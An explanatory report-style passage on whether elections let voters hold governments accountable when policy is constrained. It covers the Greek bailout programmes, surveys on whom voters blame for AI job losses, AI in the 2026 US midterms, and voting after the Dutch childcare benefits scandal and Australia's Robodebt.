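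The benefits of turnover were larger in countries that traded less and in those with weaker checks on the executive. A defeat reduced inflation by 1.05 standard deviations where the central bank had little independence and by 0.44 where it had more. These subsample comparisons give some indirect evidence that new governments achieve more when they are less constrained. But the differences by trade and by checks on the executive could generally be due to chance, so they don't establish that globalization has weakened the effect of changing governments.

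### Greece under the lenders' programmes

Greece between 2009 and 2015 is the clearest modern case of voters replacing governments that had little freedom to set policy. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank and the European Commission supervised loans whose conditions covered most economic policy.

| Date | Who governed | What happened to the lenders' programme |
|---|---|---|
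| October 2009 | The socialist party PASOK replaced the conservative New Democracy | PASOK accepted the first programme in May 2010 |
| November 2011 | Lucas Papademos led a coalition, without an election | His government agreed a second programme in early 2012 |
| June 2012 | New Democracy led a coalition that included PASOK | It continued the second programme |
| January 2015 | The left-wing party Syriza took office with a small right-wing partner | It extended the second programme and signed a third in August |
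| September 2015 | The same two parties returned | They carried out the third programme |

New Democracy had opposed the first programme, and Syriza had promised to end austerity. In July 2015, 61 per cent of voters rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum, but the government accepted a new agreement about a week later. Greek unemployment rose from about 10 per cent in 2009 to over 27 per cent in 2013, and was still about 25 per cent in 2015.

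Two facts make it harder to call this a complete failure of electoral control. Most Greeks told pollsters that they wanted to keep the euro, and leaving the programme would have put that at risk, so a government that stayed in was following one of its voters' wishes over another. Borrowing from the markets instead of the lenders would also have been very expensive, at interest of 10 to 12 per cent according to *International Constraints and Electoral Decisions*.

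Syriza's victory also affected both policy and results, though not in the way the party had promised. The third programme set a 2016 target of 0.5 per cent of GDP for the budget surplus before interest payments, compared with 4.5 per cent under the second. The economy had weakened, so any government might have won some of this relief. The confrontation with the lenders also led Greece to close its banks for three weeks and limit withdrawals for much longer.

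Ireland's Fianna Fáil lost about 24 percentage points of the vote in the February 2011 election. The new government kept to the main targets of the lenders' programme, although it reversed a cut in the minimum wage. Similarly, Portugal's main opposition parties endorsed the lenders' terms before the June 2011 election. Voters could choose who would carry out the programme, but no likely government would have rejected it.

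Portugal also shows how policy can change when a constraint loosens. Its programme ended in 2014, and the Socialist government that took office in November 2015 restored public-sector pay and four public holidays, while keeping many of the crisis-era labour reforms. This turnover changed a good deal of economic policy, whereas the earlier one had left most of it in place. However, the economy was recovering by then, so the new government could afford more.

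### Whether Greek voters stopped blaming their governments

If voters excuse governments that have no freedom to choose policy, the economic vote should have shrunk in Greece during the lenders' interventions. *International Constraints and Electoral Decisions* uses time-series models to show that it grew. In the paper's experiment, the economic vote did not vary significantly with how much freedom the government appeared to have. The details give the size of the difference the experiment could have missed.

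In June 2014, interviewers telephoned 1,045 Greeks. They told one group that the IMF would leave by the end of the year and that the government could then choose its own policies. They told a second group that the government couldn't make policy without the lenders' consent, and a third group nothing. Then they asked everyone how they expected the economy to do over the next two to three years and how they would vote.

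Across the whole sample, moving from extreme pessimism to extreme optimism about the economy raised the probability of supporting the governing parties by 47 percentage points. The coefficient on economic optimism was 0.99 in the group that heard nothing and 0.19 lower in the group that heard the government would soon be free, with a margin of error of about 0.5 on the difference. The message could therefore have strengthened the economic vote by at most about 30 per cent on the model's own scale, which is fairly good evidence against a big effect.

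But the messages didn't change beliefs much. People who heard that the government would be free moved only 0.8 points towards holding it responsible, on a 0-to-10 scale. The message about the lenders' veto had no detectable effect. The survey questions were also about the economy's future, while most economic-voting research is about its past.

Kosmidis concludes that voters will still punish politicians who blame outsiders, which gives politicians a reason to pursue better policies. This incentive can improve policy only if politicians have better policies to choose from. Where the lenders set most of the policy, a strong economic vote mainly changes which politicians carry it out.

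Voters may also judge constrained governments by how hard they try. *Daring to Fail* (2023) argues that keeping promises matters less if an incumbent tries to overturn unpopular policies, and reports supporting evidence from a survey experiment conducted before the September 2015 election. Syriza won that election with 35.5 per cent of the vote, barely less than in January, but turnout fell from 64 to 57 per cent and the party received about 320,000 fewer votes. A drawback of rewarding effort is that a government can stage a fight it expects to lose.

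### The cost to established parties

The two parties that had alternated in power in Greece together won 77 per cent of the vote in 2009 and 32 per cent in May 2012. Alonso and Ruiz-Rufino (2020), in *The costs of responsibility for the political establishment of the Eurozone (1999–2015)*, argue that the financial crisis affected established parties differently depending on whether outside lenders had intervened in their country. In a separate working paper, Alonso writes that governments in the eurozone's periphery had to honour commitments to their European partners, while those in the core could respond to their own voters.

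Outside control does not fully explain the decline of established parties, because they also lost votes in the countries that sponsored bailouts. King's College London (2021) reports that their average vote share there fell from 60 to 48 per cent. The figure comes from *Financial bailouts and the decline of establishment politics* (Ruiz-Rufino, 2021), which covers elections in eleven eurozone countries between 1991 and 2019. Ruiz-Rufino argues that citizens gradually learned that politicians would put international commitments ahead of voters' demands. This could apply in lending countries as well as borrowing ones, but established parties also had other problems in those years, such as arguments over immigration.

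The damage to these parties is evidence that voters punished them and perhaps wanted different policies, but it doesn't show that their replacements could change policy.

### Whether parties still differ in open economies

Eurozone programmes were an extreme constraint, and governments in most open economies have much more choice. Kosmidis reviews studies by Geoffrey Garrett, Layna Mosley and others that point to a positive relationship between globalization and government spending. If mobile capital forced every government to shrink, spending should have fallen. Dani Rodrik and others dispute this conclusion. Higher spending is also weak evidence that parties differ, since left and right might both spend more to protect voters from foreign shocks.

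Lawrence Ezrow and Timothy Hellwig found that economic interdependence makes parties' policy pledges less responsive to public opinion. But Daniele Girardi studied 758 national elections and found that share prices tend to fall after a narrow win for the left, which suggests that investors expect profits to depend on which party governs. However, falling share prices may also push a new left-wing government towards the policies investors prefer.

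Convergence is plausible in company taxation because multinational firms can move profits or investment abroad. The average statutory rate in the OECD fell from about 32 per cent in 2000 to about 24 per cent two decades later. In Britain, changes in the rate haven't followed party lines. Labour cut the main rate from 33 to 28 per cent between 1997 and 2008, and Conservative-led governments cut it to 19. A Conservative government then raised it to 25 per cent in 2023, and Labour promised before its 2024 victory not to raise it further.

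American parties have differed more. Republicans cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent in 2017. Democrats later tried to raise it to 28 per cent, but opposition within their own party blocked the increase, so the failure is weak evidence that global competition keeps rates down. In 2022 they did introduce a 15 per cent minimum tax on the reported profits of very large companies.

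A new government may also choose to keep its predecessor's policy. In 2011, France and Germany pressed Ireland's new government to raise its 12.5 per cent corporation tax rate in return for cheaper loans. The government refused, as its predecessor had, because both wanted to keep attracting foreign firms. An analyst who saw only that the rate stayed the same after a change of government might wrongly conclude that outsiders had imposed it.

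Foreign governments can protect multinationals as well. In June 2025, Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies a day before the first payments were due, after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. In Europe, EU law sets many of the rules for large technology companies, so no member state can repeal those rules by changing its government. That does not mean elected governments collectively have no control over these firms.

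These cases show several ways policy can stay the same, but not how common each one is. A better test of party differences would compare countries where the left narrowly won with countries where the right narrowly won, and track how each government taxed and regulated multinational firms. Comparing incumbents with challengers puts left and right parties in both groups.

### Following a government after a turnover

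An analyst with one election to study can't run a regression discontinuity, but can borrow most of its logic.

1. List five to ten policies on which the main parties made different promises, and the outcomes that each policy should affect. Do this before looking at the results, since something always changes after an election.
2. Record each policy and outcome for the three years before the election. Using only the final year would exaggerate any recovery from a slump.
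3. Choose comparison countries that voted at about the same time and kept their governments, preferably by a narrow margin. They should have similar trade, debt, currency arrangements and obligations to lenders.
4. Subtract the average change in the comparison countries from the change in the country that replaced its government.
5. Where a policy did not change, find out whether the government tried to change it and who stopped it. Courts, coalition partners, lenders and firms leave different evidence, such as rulings, leaked drafts, loan conditions and cancelled investments.

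Different items need different amounts of time:

| What to follow | Examples | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| What the government attempts | Bills, budget proposals, negotiations with lenders or large firms | During the first year |
| What becomes policy | Tax rates, spending by purpose, the minimum wage, penalties on multinational firms | After one to two years |
| What people experience | Unemployment, real wages, poverty, hospital waiting times | After three to four years |

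Suppose unemployment falls by 2 points in a country after a turnover, and by an average of 1.5 points in 19 comparison countries. The estimated effect of the turnover is a fall of half a point. If six of the 19 had larger falls than the country with the turnover, the difference could easily be due to chance. If none did, the result is stronger evidence of an effect, because a country picked at random from the 20 would have the largest fall only 5 per cent of the time.

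A government may not last long enough for the final check. In the study by Marx and colleagues, the effects of turnover took about three years to build up. None of the Greek governments that took office between October 2009 and January 2015 lasted three years. Even with complete control of economic policy, they might have left office before their policies had much effect.

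## Finding out whom voters hold responsible for the effects of AI

A government has little electoral reason to act on AI's effects on jobs and prices unless voters connect those effects with its decisions. Researchers therefore measure attribution, a voter's belief about who or what caused an outcome. They ask people whom they blame, run experiments that vary the cause of a job loss, and compare votes in places where a technology has spread more and less.

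A worker who loses a job to software might think that the employer caused the loss, that the government should have prevented it, and that the software company should pay for it. Surveys about AI often measure only one of these beliefs. They least often measure the belief about the government, which matters most for electoral accountability.

### Asking people whom they blame

In the summer of 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked Americans who had lost a job in the past year whether AI or automation had played a role. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* (2025) reports that 73 per cent said it had not, 13 per cent said it had reduced the need for their role or replaced them, and 14 per cent weren't sure. Only 139 people responded, so the true share who point to AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 20 per cent.

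People also may not know why they lost their jobs. An employer might blame a weak market for cuts that AI made possible, or blame AI for cuts the employer would have made anyway. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who works with Democratic candidates, acknowledged that it is difficult to identify when automation has cost someone a job. And if a firm stops hiring junior staff, the people who would have got those jobs have no layoff to explain, and Verasight's question does not cover them.

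The question also leaves out the government, which Brutger and Guisinger included as a possible answer in *Framing Layoffs*, a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in the summer of 2020. Everyone read a news report about General Motors' plan to close several plants, then chose the main reason for the closures. Among people who read only the basic report, 41 per cent chose failed management at General Motors, 32 per cent failed government policies and 27 per cent other reasons.

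Other groups read the same report with an explanation added. These are some of the changes compared with the basic report, in percentage points:

| Explanation added | Blame government policies | Blame General Motors |
|---|---|---|
| New tariffs had made steel and aluminium dearer | Up 27 | Down 18 |
| Lower tariffs had let in more foreign cars | Up 16 | Down 7 |
| The pandemic had reduced demand | No effect | Down 12 |

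The two explanations about tariffs contradict each other, yet both made people blame the government more. Naming a government policy seems to have mattered more than the specific criticism of it. The pandemic explanation focused on the recession and mentioned the government only in passing, as a source of uncertainty about a possible stimulus. It made people blame the company less without making them blame the government more.

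If the same is true of AI, a company that presents layoffs as a response to new technology would protect both itself and the government from blame, while an opposition party that says the president blocked regulation would expose the government to more blame. This is a guess based on a study of car factories. The study included an explanation about shifting demand and the company's plans to invest in electric and self-driving cars, which had no significant effect on blame for General Motors.

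The survey also asked about "government policies" without naming a president or party. An American could have chosen that answer in 2020 while thinking of 1990s trade agreements and still have voted for Donald Trump.

### Changing the cause of a layoff

In *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025) asked 3,500 Americans to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 people. Respondents were randomly assigned to read that the company was moving production abroad, replacing the workers with new technology or going bankrupt. They then said how much they agreed that political leaders should prevent layoffs of that kind.

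Compared with bankruptcy, offshoring raised the demand for political action by 14 percentage points and automation raised it by 9. So people do not treat automation as a natural event that politicians can do nothing about. (The paper calls the effect of offshoring about twice that of automation, but these figures make it about one and a half times.) Offshoring, but not automation, also made respondents more favourable to leaders with authoritarian traits, such as a willingness to use force.

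The experiment held the number and location of the lost jobs constant, which helps isolate the effect of the cause. But a factory that moves abroad closes on a particular day, often with news coverage, while software may take over an office's work a few tasks at a time. The political difference between offshoring and automation could therefore be larger in practice than in the survey, where every respondent learned of 1,000 layoffs and their cause.

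*Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether candidates could win support by promising to protect workers from economic shocks. Respondents in ten countries read excerpts from speeches that promised protection against offshoring, against automation and AI, or against changes in consumer demand. Some speeches also used populist language, some used both populist and ethno-nationalist language, and some used neither. Promises about technology won less support overall than promises about the other shocks, although every style of speech appealed to workers who felt vulnerable to technology.

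Voters preferred protection against changes in consumer demand even though there was no foreigner to blame for them. The lack of a foreigner to blame therefore can't fully explain the weak political response to automation, though it is a common explanation. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, propose another reason. Economic nationalists want their country to be self-sufficient, so they hesitate to restrict industries in which it leads the world, such as high technology. If this is right, nationalists in the United States should resist restricting AI more than nationalists in countries that import most of their AI.

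These experiments are better evidence about automation in general than about current AI. Baccini and colleagues ran their survey in December 2021 and January 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (April 2026) listed reactions to job losses from new AI technologies among the topics the team still planned to study.

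Nor do they measure punishment of the government in office. Someone may think that leaders should prevent layoffs from automation but keep voting for the incumbent, because the opposition would have done no better. A more direct experiment would measure approval of the incumbent and vary two facts: whether AI or a loss of customers caused the layoffs, and whether the government had rejected a law to limit layoffs from AI. The equation would be

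approval = a + bA + cR + dAR

where A is 1 if AI caused the layoffs and R is 1 if the government had rejected the law. Some people will dislike the government for rejecting the law whatever caused these layoffs, and c measures that. If d is negative, rejecting the law costs the government more when AI is what took the jobs, which is what we would expect if voters hold it responsible for those losses.

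Such an experiment needs many respondents. If 3,500 people were divided equally among the four combinations, and approval on a 0-to-10 scale had a standard deviation of 3.5, the margin of error on d would be nearly half a point. That is about the size of the drop in approval that Aytaç and colleagues found when they reminded Americans of inflation.

### Automation risk and opinions of trade and immigration

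Workers might also blame the wrong cause. In *Misattributed blame*, Wu (2021) tested whether workers at risk from automation direct their anxiety at foreigners, using the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of voters. Wu matched each respondent's job description to a detailed occupation, and each occupation to an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how easily computers could take it over.

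Workers at greater risk were more likely to oppose trade agreements and want less immigration, even after controls for education, income, party, nationalism and attitudes to other ethnic groups. Moving from the lowest to the highest risk multiplied the odds of a more restrictive answer by about 1.6 for immigration and 1.4 for trade. Risk had no significant relationship with opinions of offshoring. Wu suggests this could be because 70 per cent of all respondents already wanted the government to discourage it.

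The pattern also held for workers in sectors that face little foreign competition. Imports are unlikely to take a waiter's job, so when waiters at risk from automation oppose trade agreements, this looks more like misplaced blame than self-interest. Hardly anyone was thinking about automation as a political issue. When asked to name the country's most important problem, respondents gave 3,650 answers, and only three mentioned automation or technology.

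However, the survey had no question about what was threatening workers' jobs, so Wu infers misplaced blame from a correlation. A cashier who expects to lose her job to a machine might want less immigration because she will soon be competing with immigrants for other jobs. She would give the answer that Wu treats as a sign of misplaced blame, even though she correctly identified the machine as the threat to her job.

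Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people that automation was the greater threat to jobs. This did not change their views on trade or immigration, which suggests that workers don't hold those views simply because they don't know about automation. The views may have little to do with jobs, or learning about one threat may not make people less worried about another.

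A government can still lose votes over misplaced blame. In 2016, a worker who blamed imports for the effects of automation had a reason to vote against the party that had negotiated the latest trade agreement. Losing votes this way gives a government a reason to restrict trade, but not to manage automation better. Economic voting could therefore be strong and still create the wrong incentive.

### Comparing votes in more and less exposed places

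Researchers can avoid asking about blame at all by comparing election results across places:

change in the incumbent party's vote share = a + bE + controls

Here E is exposure to the technology, for example the number of new robots per thousand workers. If b is negative, the incumbent party did worse where there were more robots.

Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen made this kind of comparison for the 2016 presidential election. According to a summary by IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, they found that Trump did better in local labour markets that were more exposed to robots. They also calculated that he would have lost if robots had not become more common in several key states. Less than one percentage point separated the candidates in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, so almost anything that moved a few votes there could have changed the result.

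The comparison also doesn't show whom voters blamed. Since the Democrats held the presidency, the result could mean that voters punished the incumbent party for lost jobs or that they liked Trump's promises on trade. The two explanations predict different results for 2020, when Trump was the incumbent. If voters punish whoever is in office, places that had added many robots since 2016 should have turned against him.

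Baccini and colleagues point out another difficulty. Robots displaced the most workers in manufacturing areas that also faced competition from imports, so a researcher who measured imports badly would attribute some of the effect of imports to robots.

The effects of AI are harder to locate geographically than those of robots. Generative AI mostly affects office work, which is common in cities, while the data centres it runs on are often in rural areas and may bring higher electricity bills, construction jobs and tax revenue. A county's exposure could therefore be high or low depending on the measure used. The comparison also misses any effect that is the same everywhere, because the constant a absorbs it. If fear of AI lowered the incumbent party's vote by 2 points in every county, b would be zero.

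### Voters want action but rarely act

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. In the control group of 3,304, two thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. This suggests that most voters think politicians can do something about the effects of AI, which they would have to believe before punishing a government for doing nothing.

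Everyone outside the control group read a statement by a fictional politician. The optimistic statement promised to promote AI, the pessimistic one to protect workers from it, and the balanced one to do both. These were the effects, in percentage points:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 | Down 3.0 |
| Balanced | Up 4.0 | Down 3.5 |
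| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement, which an opposition party would be most likely to use, had no significant effect on signing, so Battiston and colleagues go too far when they conclude that politicizing AI reduces people's willingness to mobilize. The other two results may also be due to the study's design. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. The control group had no such questions, so it may have had more patience left for a petition.

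The change in policy preferences didn't last. When the researchers interviewed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. Although 45 per cent of the control group said they would sign a petition, only about 3 per cent of the full sample did. A single speech about AI seems to temporarily change what people say they want, without making them do more about it. Real campaigns could have a larger effect, because voters hear their messages many times and usually know which party they come from.

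Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports on a more recent American poll, conducted before the 2026 midterms by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works with Democrats. In it, 55 per cent agreed that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates. Because the statement combines two ideas, some people may have agreed with it when they wanted only a limit on profits.

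The same poll found that nearly 60 per cent, including half of 2024 Trump voters, preferred government help for workers who lose jobs to AI over incentives for AI companies to innovate. Nearly four in five were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers. So people can want companies to pay and still expect the government to act. The poll doesn't show how many would vote against a government that failed to act. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen faster than any other over the year.

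### What parties offer

Voters who want to punish a government over AI also need a party that would do something different. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined about 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. They used keywords to find speeches that might be about AI, then had a language model identify the 5,317 that linked AI to work and classify what each speaker proposed. In a check of 538 speeches, the model and a researcher agreed about 98 per cent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work.

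These speeches made up only about 0.3 per cent of the total, but their share roughly tripled over the period, from about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, because members of parliament talked more about AI and a growing part of that talk was about work.

Fifty-five per cent of the proposals were to encourage or invest in AI, 22 per cent to regulate or restrict it, 21 per cent to train workers and only 2 per cent to compensate people who lost out. The last figure looks very low next to the polls, partly because Chueri and Törnberg count a tax on robots as regulation. A proposal to make companies pay for replacing workers could therefore fall under regulation even if it aimed to help those workers.

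Conservative, liberal and Christian democratic parties mostly described AI as an opportunity. So did radical right parties, even though earlier research found that workers at risk from automation were more likely to support those parties. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, but more of their proposals encouraged AI than restricted it. Only the radical left mainly proposed regulation, and the greens were evenly divided.

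Where conservatives and social democrats take turns in office, voters could therefore dismiss a government over AI and get another that also mostly wants to encourage the technology. This is more worrying for accountability than the small number of speeches, because parties can quickly start talking about an issue once they begin to lose votes over it.

Governing parties were also more favourable to AI than opposition parties, after adjusting for party family, country and year. Parties may soften their criticism once they have to run the economy, or those that favour AI may win more often. Chueri and Törnberg don't claim to know which. Finding out would require tracking the same parties as they enter and leave government. If parties change their position when they take office, opposition speeches are a poor guide to what voters would get by replacing the government.

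### The midterms of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, American voters gave the Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. The AP Voter Poll, a survey of more than 100,000 voters for the Associated Press and several television networks, included questions about the economy and AI. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) gives the main results.

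About two thirds of voters said Trump's policies had fuelled inflation. In a similar survey in 2022, only about half said this of Joe Biden's policies, although inflation was then about 8 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent in 2026. Whether voters blame the president evidently doesn't depend only on how fast prices are rising. Trump had imposed large tariffs and started a war with Iran that raised energy prices, so voters could point to particular decisions. This fits the General Motors experiment, in which people blamed the government more when the news report linked the closures to tariffs.

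Democrats won far less than two thirds of the vote, so many people must have blamed Trump's policies for inflation and still voted Republican. Even when voters say directly whom they blame, we can't tell how many votes the blame changed.

The results for AI are less direct evidence of whom voters hold responsible. About six in ten voters said AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, and about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote. The question about society doesn't mention the president, so a voter could expect AI to do harm and blame the companies, both parties or nobody in particular.

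The same story describes building AI infrastructure as the major driver of economic growth. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent and share prices had risen by more than 10 per cent that year, yet the president's party lost heavily. Voters may still have given Republicans some credit for growth. If each percentage point of growth adds 0.8 points to the party's vote share, and AI investment added one point of growth, Republicans would have done 0.8 points worse without that investment. They could have gained those 0.8 points and lost many more over prices. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms, and economic voting tends to be weak in congressional elections.

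But growth of this kind probably wins fewer votes than most. Spending on data centres raises GDP, but much of the income goes to equipment suppliers, builders and shareholders. About six in ten voters who earned less than $50,000 a year said they were worse off than two years earlier. The 2026 growth rate could therefore mislead a researcher in the same way as Ireland's 2015 figure.

### How many votes AI changed

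Estimates of how much AI mattered vary enormously with the wording of the question. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) collects several, and Mills reports one from Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal:

| Poll | What voters reported | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| AP Voter Poll | Whether it was a "crucial" factor | About a quarter |
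| Ohio voters, quoted by Cato Institute | Whether it was a crucial or major factor | 55 per cent |
| *New York Times* and Siena, October | The most important issue in their vote | Under 1 per cent |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1 per cent, in last place |
| Gallup | The importance of 11 issues | 10th |

These results are compatible. Voters who rate each issue separately can call any number of issues crucial. In the AP Voter Poll, about half called high prices crucial and a slim majority said the same of corruption, so the total including AI exceeds 100 per cent. Voters who can choose only one issue will mostly choose the cost of living, even if AI matters to them.

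None of the figures measures AI's effect on the vote, which is the difference between the actual result and the result if voters had not been concerned about AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of voters call AI crucial and 70 per cent of them vote Democratic, while everyone else divides equally. The Democrats get 55 per cent. The poll would show the same figures whether the voters who call AI crucial would otherwise have divided equally too, in which case concern about AI added 5 points to the Democratic share, or would have voted the same way anyway, in which case it added nothing.

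The Cato Institute notes that voters who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor were more likely to back Democrats. But Trump had promoted AI enthusiastically, so some people may have turned against it because they already disliked him. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area but still predominantly voted Republican. This is a reason to doubt that opinions on AI translated easily into votes.

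The 1 per cent figure could also understate AI's influence. According to Mills, voters complained that data centres were raising their electricity bills. Someone who voted against the Republicans because of a higher bill would probably tell a pollster that the cost of living had decided their vote. The AI boom was also raising share prices, which may have won the Republicans some votes from people who never thought about AI. A single estimate of AI's effect on the vote would have to combine all of these effects.

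Early analyses of the election disagree about the reasons for the result. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped fuel the Democratic victories, and that groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into wins. CBS News (2026), in its overview of the exit polls, attributes the result to the economy, tariffs, immigration enforcement and the war with Iran, without mentioning AI.

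The results of individual races don't show whom voters hold responsible for the effects of AI. CBS News reports that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both made data centres a central part of their campaigns and won. But Hinojosa's opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had also become more sceptical of data centres before he lost, according to Mills. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had become more sceptical too, and he won. Abbott and Shapiro moved in the same direction on AI but got opposite results, which fits a national swing against Republicans better than a large effect of AI.

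Comparing states on voters' opinions of AI wouldn't help much either. The Cato Institute reports that 58 per cent of voters in Ohio, 56 per cent in Texas and 55 per cent in Mississippi thought AI would hurt society. Opinions that vary so little can't explain much of the difference between those states' election results.

A panel survey could do better, but researchers would need to have recorded people's 2024 votes and their opinions of AI before the campaign, then interview them again after the midterms. Among people with the same earlier vote and the same views of prices and Trump, they could check whether those more worried about AI were more likely to switch parties. If one in twenty of the voters who called AI crucial switched from the Republicans to the Democrats because of it, the Democratic share would rise by about 1.25 points. That could decide a close Senate race, but a survey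 would need thousands of respondents to detect it.

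## Elections held after harm from automated decisions and data centres

Elections held after a known harm show what voters did about it, whereas polls about AI mostly record what people expect from it. Dutch and Australian benefit agencies used automated systems while wrongly demanding money from many thousands of people. In the American state of Georgia, people voted after steep rises in electricity prices and during a rush to build data centres. In each case, accountability can be traced all the way from the harm to what officials did after the vote.

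### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of inquiry of the Dutch House of Representatives, describes how a self-learning model picked out suspicious applications, which staff then checked by hand. The model used several dozen indicators and learned from past examples of correct and incorrect claims. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the data protection authority later found its use discriminatory.

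Calling the affair an AI scandal puts too much of the blame on the software, which selected parents for checks but didn't set the penalty. If officials found an error, they could cancel the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare cost €11,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and the parents paid €900 of the remaining €1,000. A proportionate rule would have reduced the allowance by about €90. Under the "all or nothing" rule, the parents owed €10,000. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud. The inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles, so its report doesn't show how many victims the model had selected.

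Several institutions were legally responsible. The Ministry of Social Affairs set the conditions for the allowance, while the tax administration, part of the Ministry of Finance, paid and recovered it. Parliament had passed the law without a hardship clause, and the courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Prime Minister Mark Rutte had chaired a ministerial committee on fraud, but the inquiry found that the committee had virtually no influence over the tax administration's methods.

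Voters knew most of this by the election of March 2021. The inquiry had reported in December, and the cabinet had resigned on 15 January. In February, DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that parents would get at least €30,000 each and that the tax office had admitted singling out about 11,000 families as dual nationals. Other details emerged only after the vote. In June, NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021) relayed a report that officials had suggested not filing an important memo, which would have kept it out of answers to parliament.

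Rutte's party, the VVD, came first again and went from 33 seats to 34. The four governing parties together rose from 76 to 78. The Socialist Party, whose MP Renske Leijten had helped expose the scandal, fell from 14 to 9. Labour's leader, Lodewijk Asscher, had been Minister of Social Affairs until 2017. He withdrew as leader in January, and the party kept its nine seats.

The scandal may still have lost the government votes. The VVD might have won 39 seats without it, since the election was held during the pandemic, when many voters wanted an experienced prime minister. But the resignation was a small penalty. The cabinet gave up two months of its term and stayed on as caretaker, and the same four parties formed the next government in January 2022.

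The Netherlands' highest administrative court had already ended the most harmful rule in 2019. But in the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a second committee of inquiry blamed the cabinet, parliament, the benefit agencies and the courts, and warned that the underlying patterns persisted. Many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

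Some of the electoral reaction may have come late. Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat MP who had also pursued the scandal, founded a party that promised better government and won 20 of the 150 seats in November 2023. The VVD, no longer led by Rutte, fell to 24. But the election followed the government's collapse over asylum policy, and Omtzigt's party lost all its seats two years later.

### Robodebt

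Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, compared the income that people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. The student's income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. The system would therefore record A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits, although the student had reported correctly each time. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert report for the later inquiry found that averaging assumed stable earnings, which many people on benefits don't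 have.

The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, which argues for a public inquiry. It pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

Legal responsibility was clearer than in the Netherlands. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and ministers from the governing Liberal–National Coalition had approved it in 2015. One of them, Scott Morrison, the minister for social services at the time, was prime minister at the elections of May 2019 and May 2022.

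By 2019 anyone who followed the news could have known that the scheme was producing false debts. The report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals had repeatedly ruled against averaging. But the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the government could still maintain that the scheme was lawful. The Federal Court did not rule against the scheme until November 2019, six months after the election.

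The Coalition won in 2019 with 51.5 per cent of the two-party vote, up from 50.4 per cent. This measure counts each ballot for whichever of the Coalition and Labor the voter ranked higher. In 2022 the Coalition's share fell to 47.9 per cent and it lost office. Robodebt was one of many possible reasons, along with climate policy, living costs and Morrison's unpopularity. If a tenth of the 433,000 people with Robodebt debts had switched from the Coalition to Labor because of them, they would account for about 0.3 points of the 3.7-point swing. Relatives and sympathetic strangers could have added to that, but it would have taken a large number of them to make much difference.

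The scheme ended because of the court case. The Coalition government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019 and cancelled the debts in 2020, well before it lost power. The change of government led to an inquiry. Labor had promised a royal commission, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, and set one up three months after winning.

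The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations and found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison denied this. The finding would have been useful to voters in 2019 or 2022, when they were deciding whether to keep him as prime minister.

### Electricity bills in Georgia

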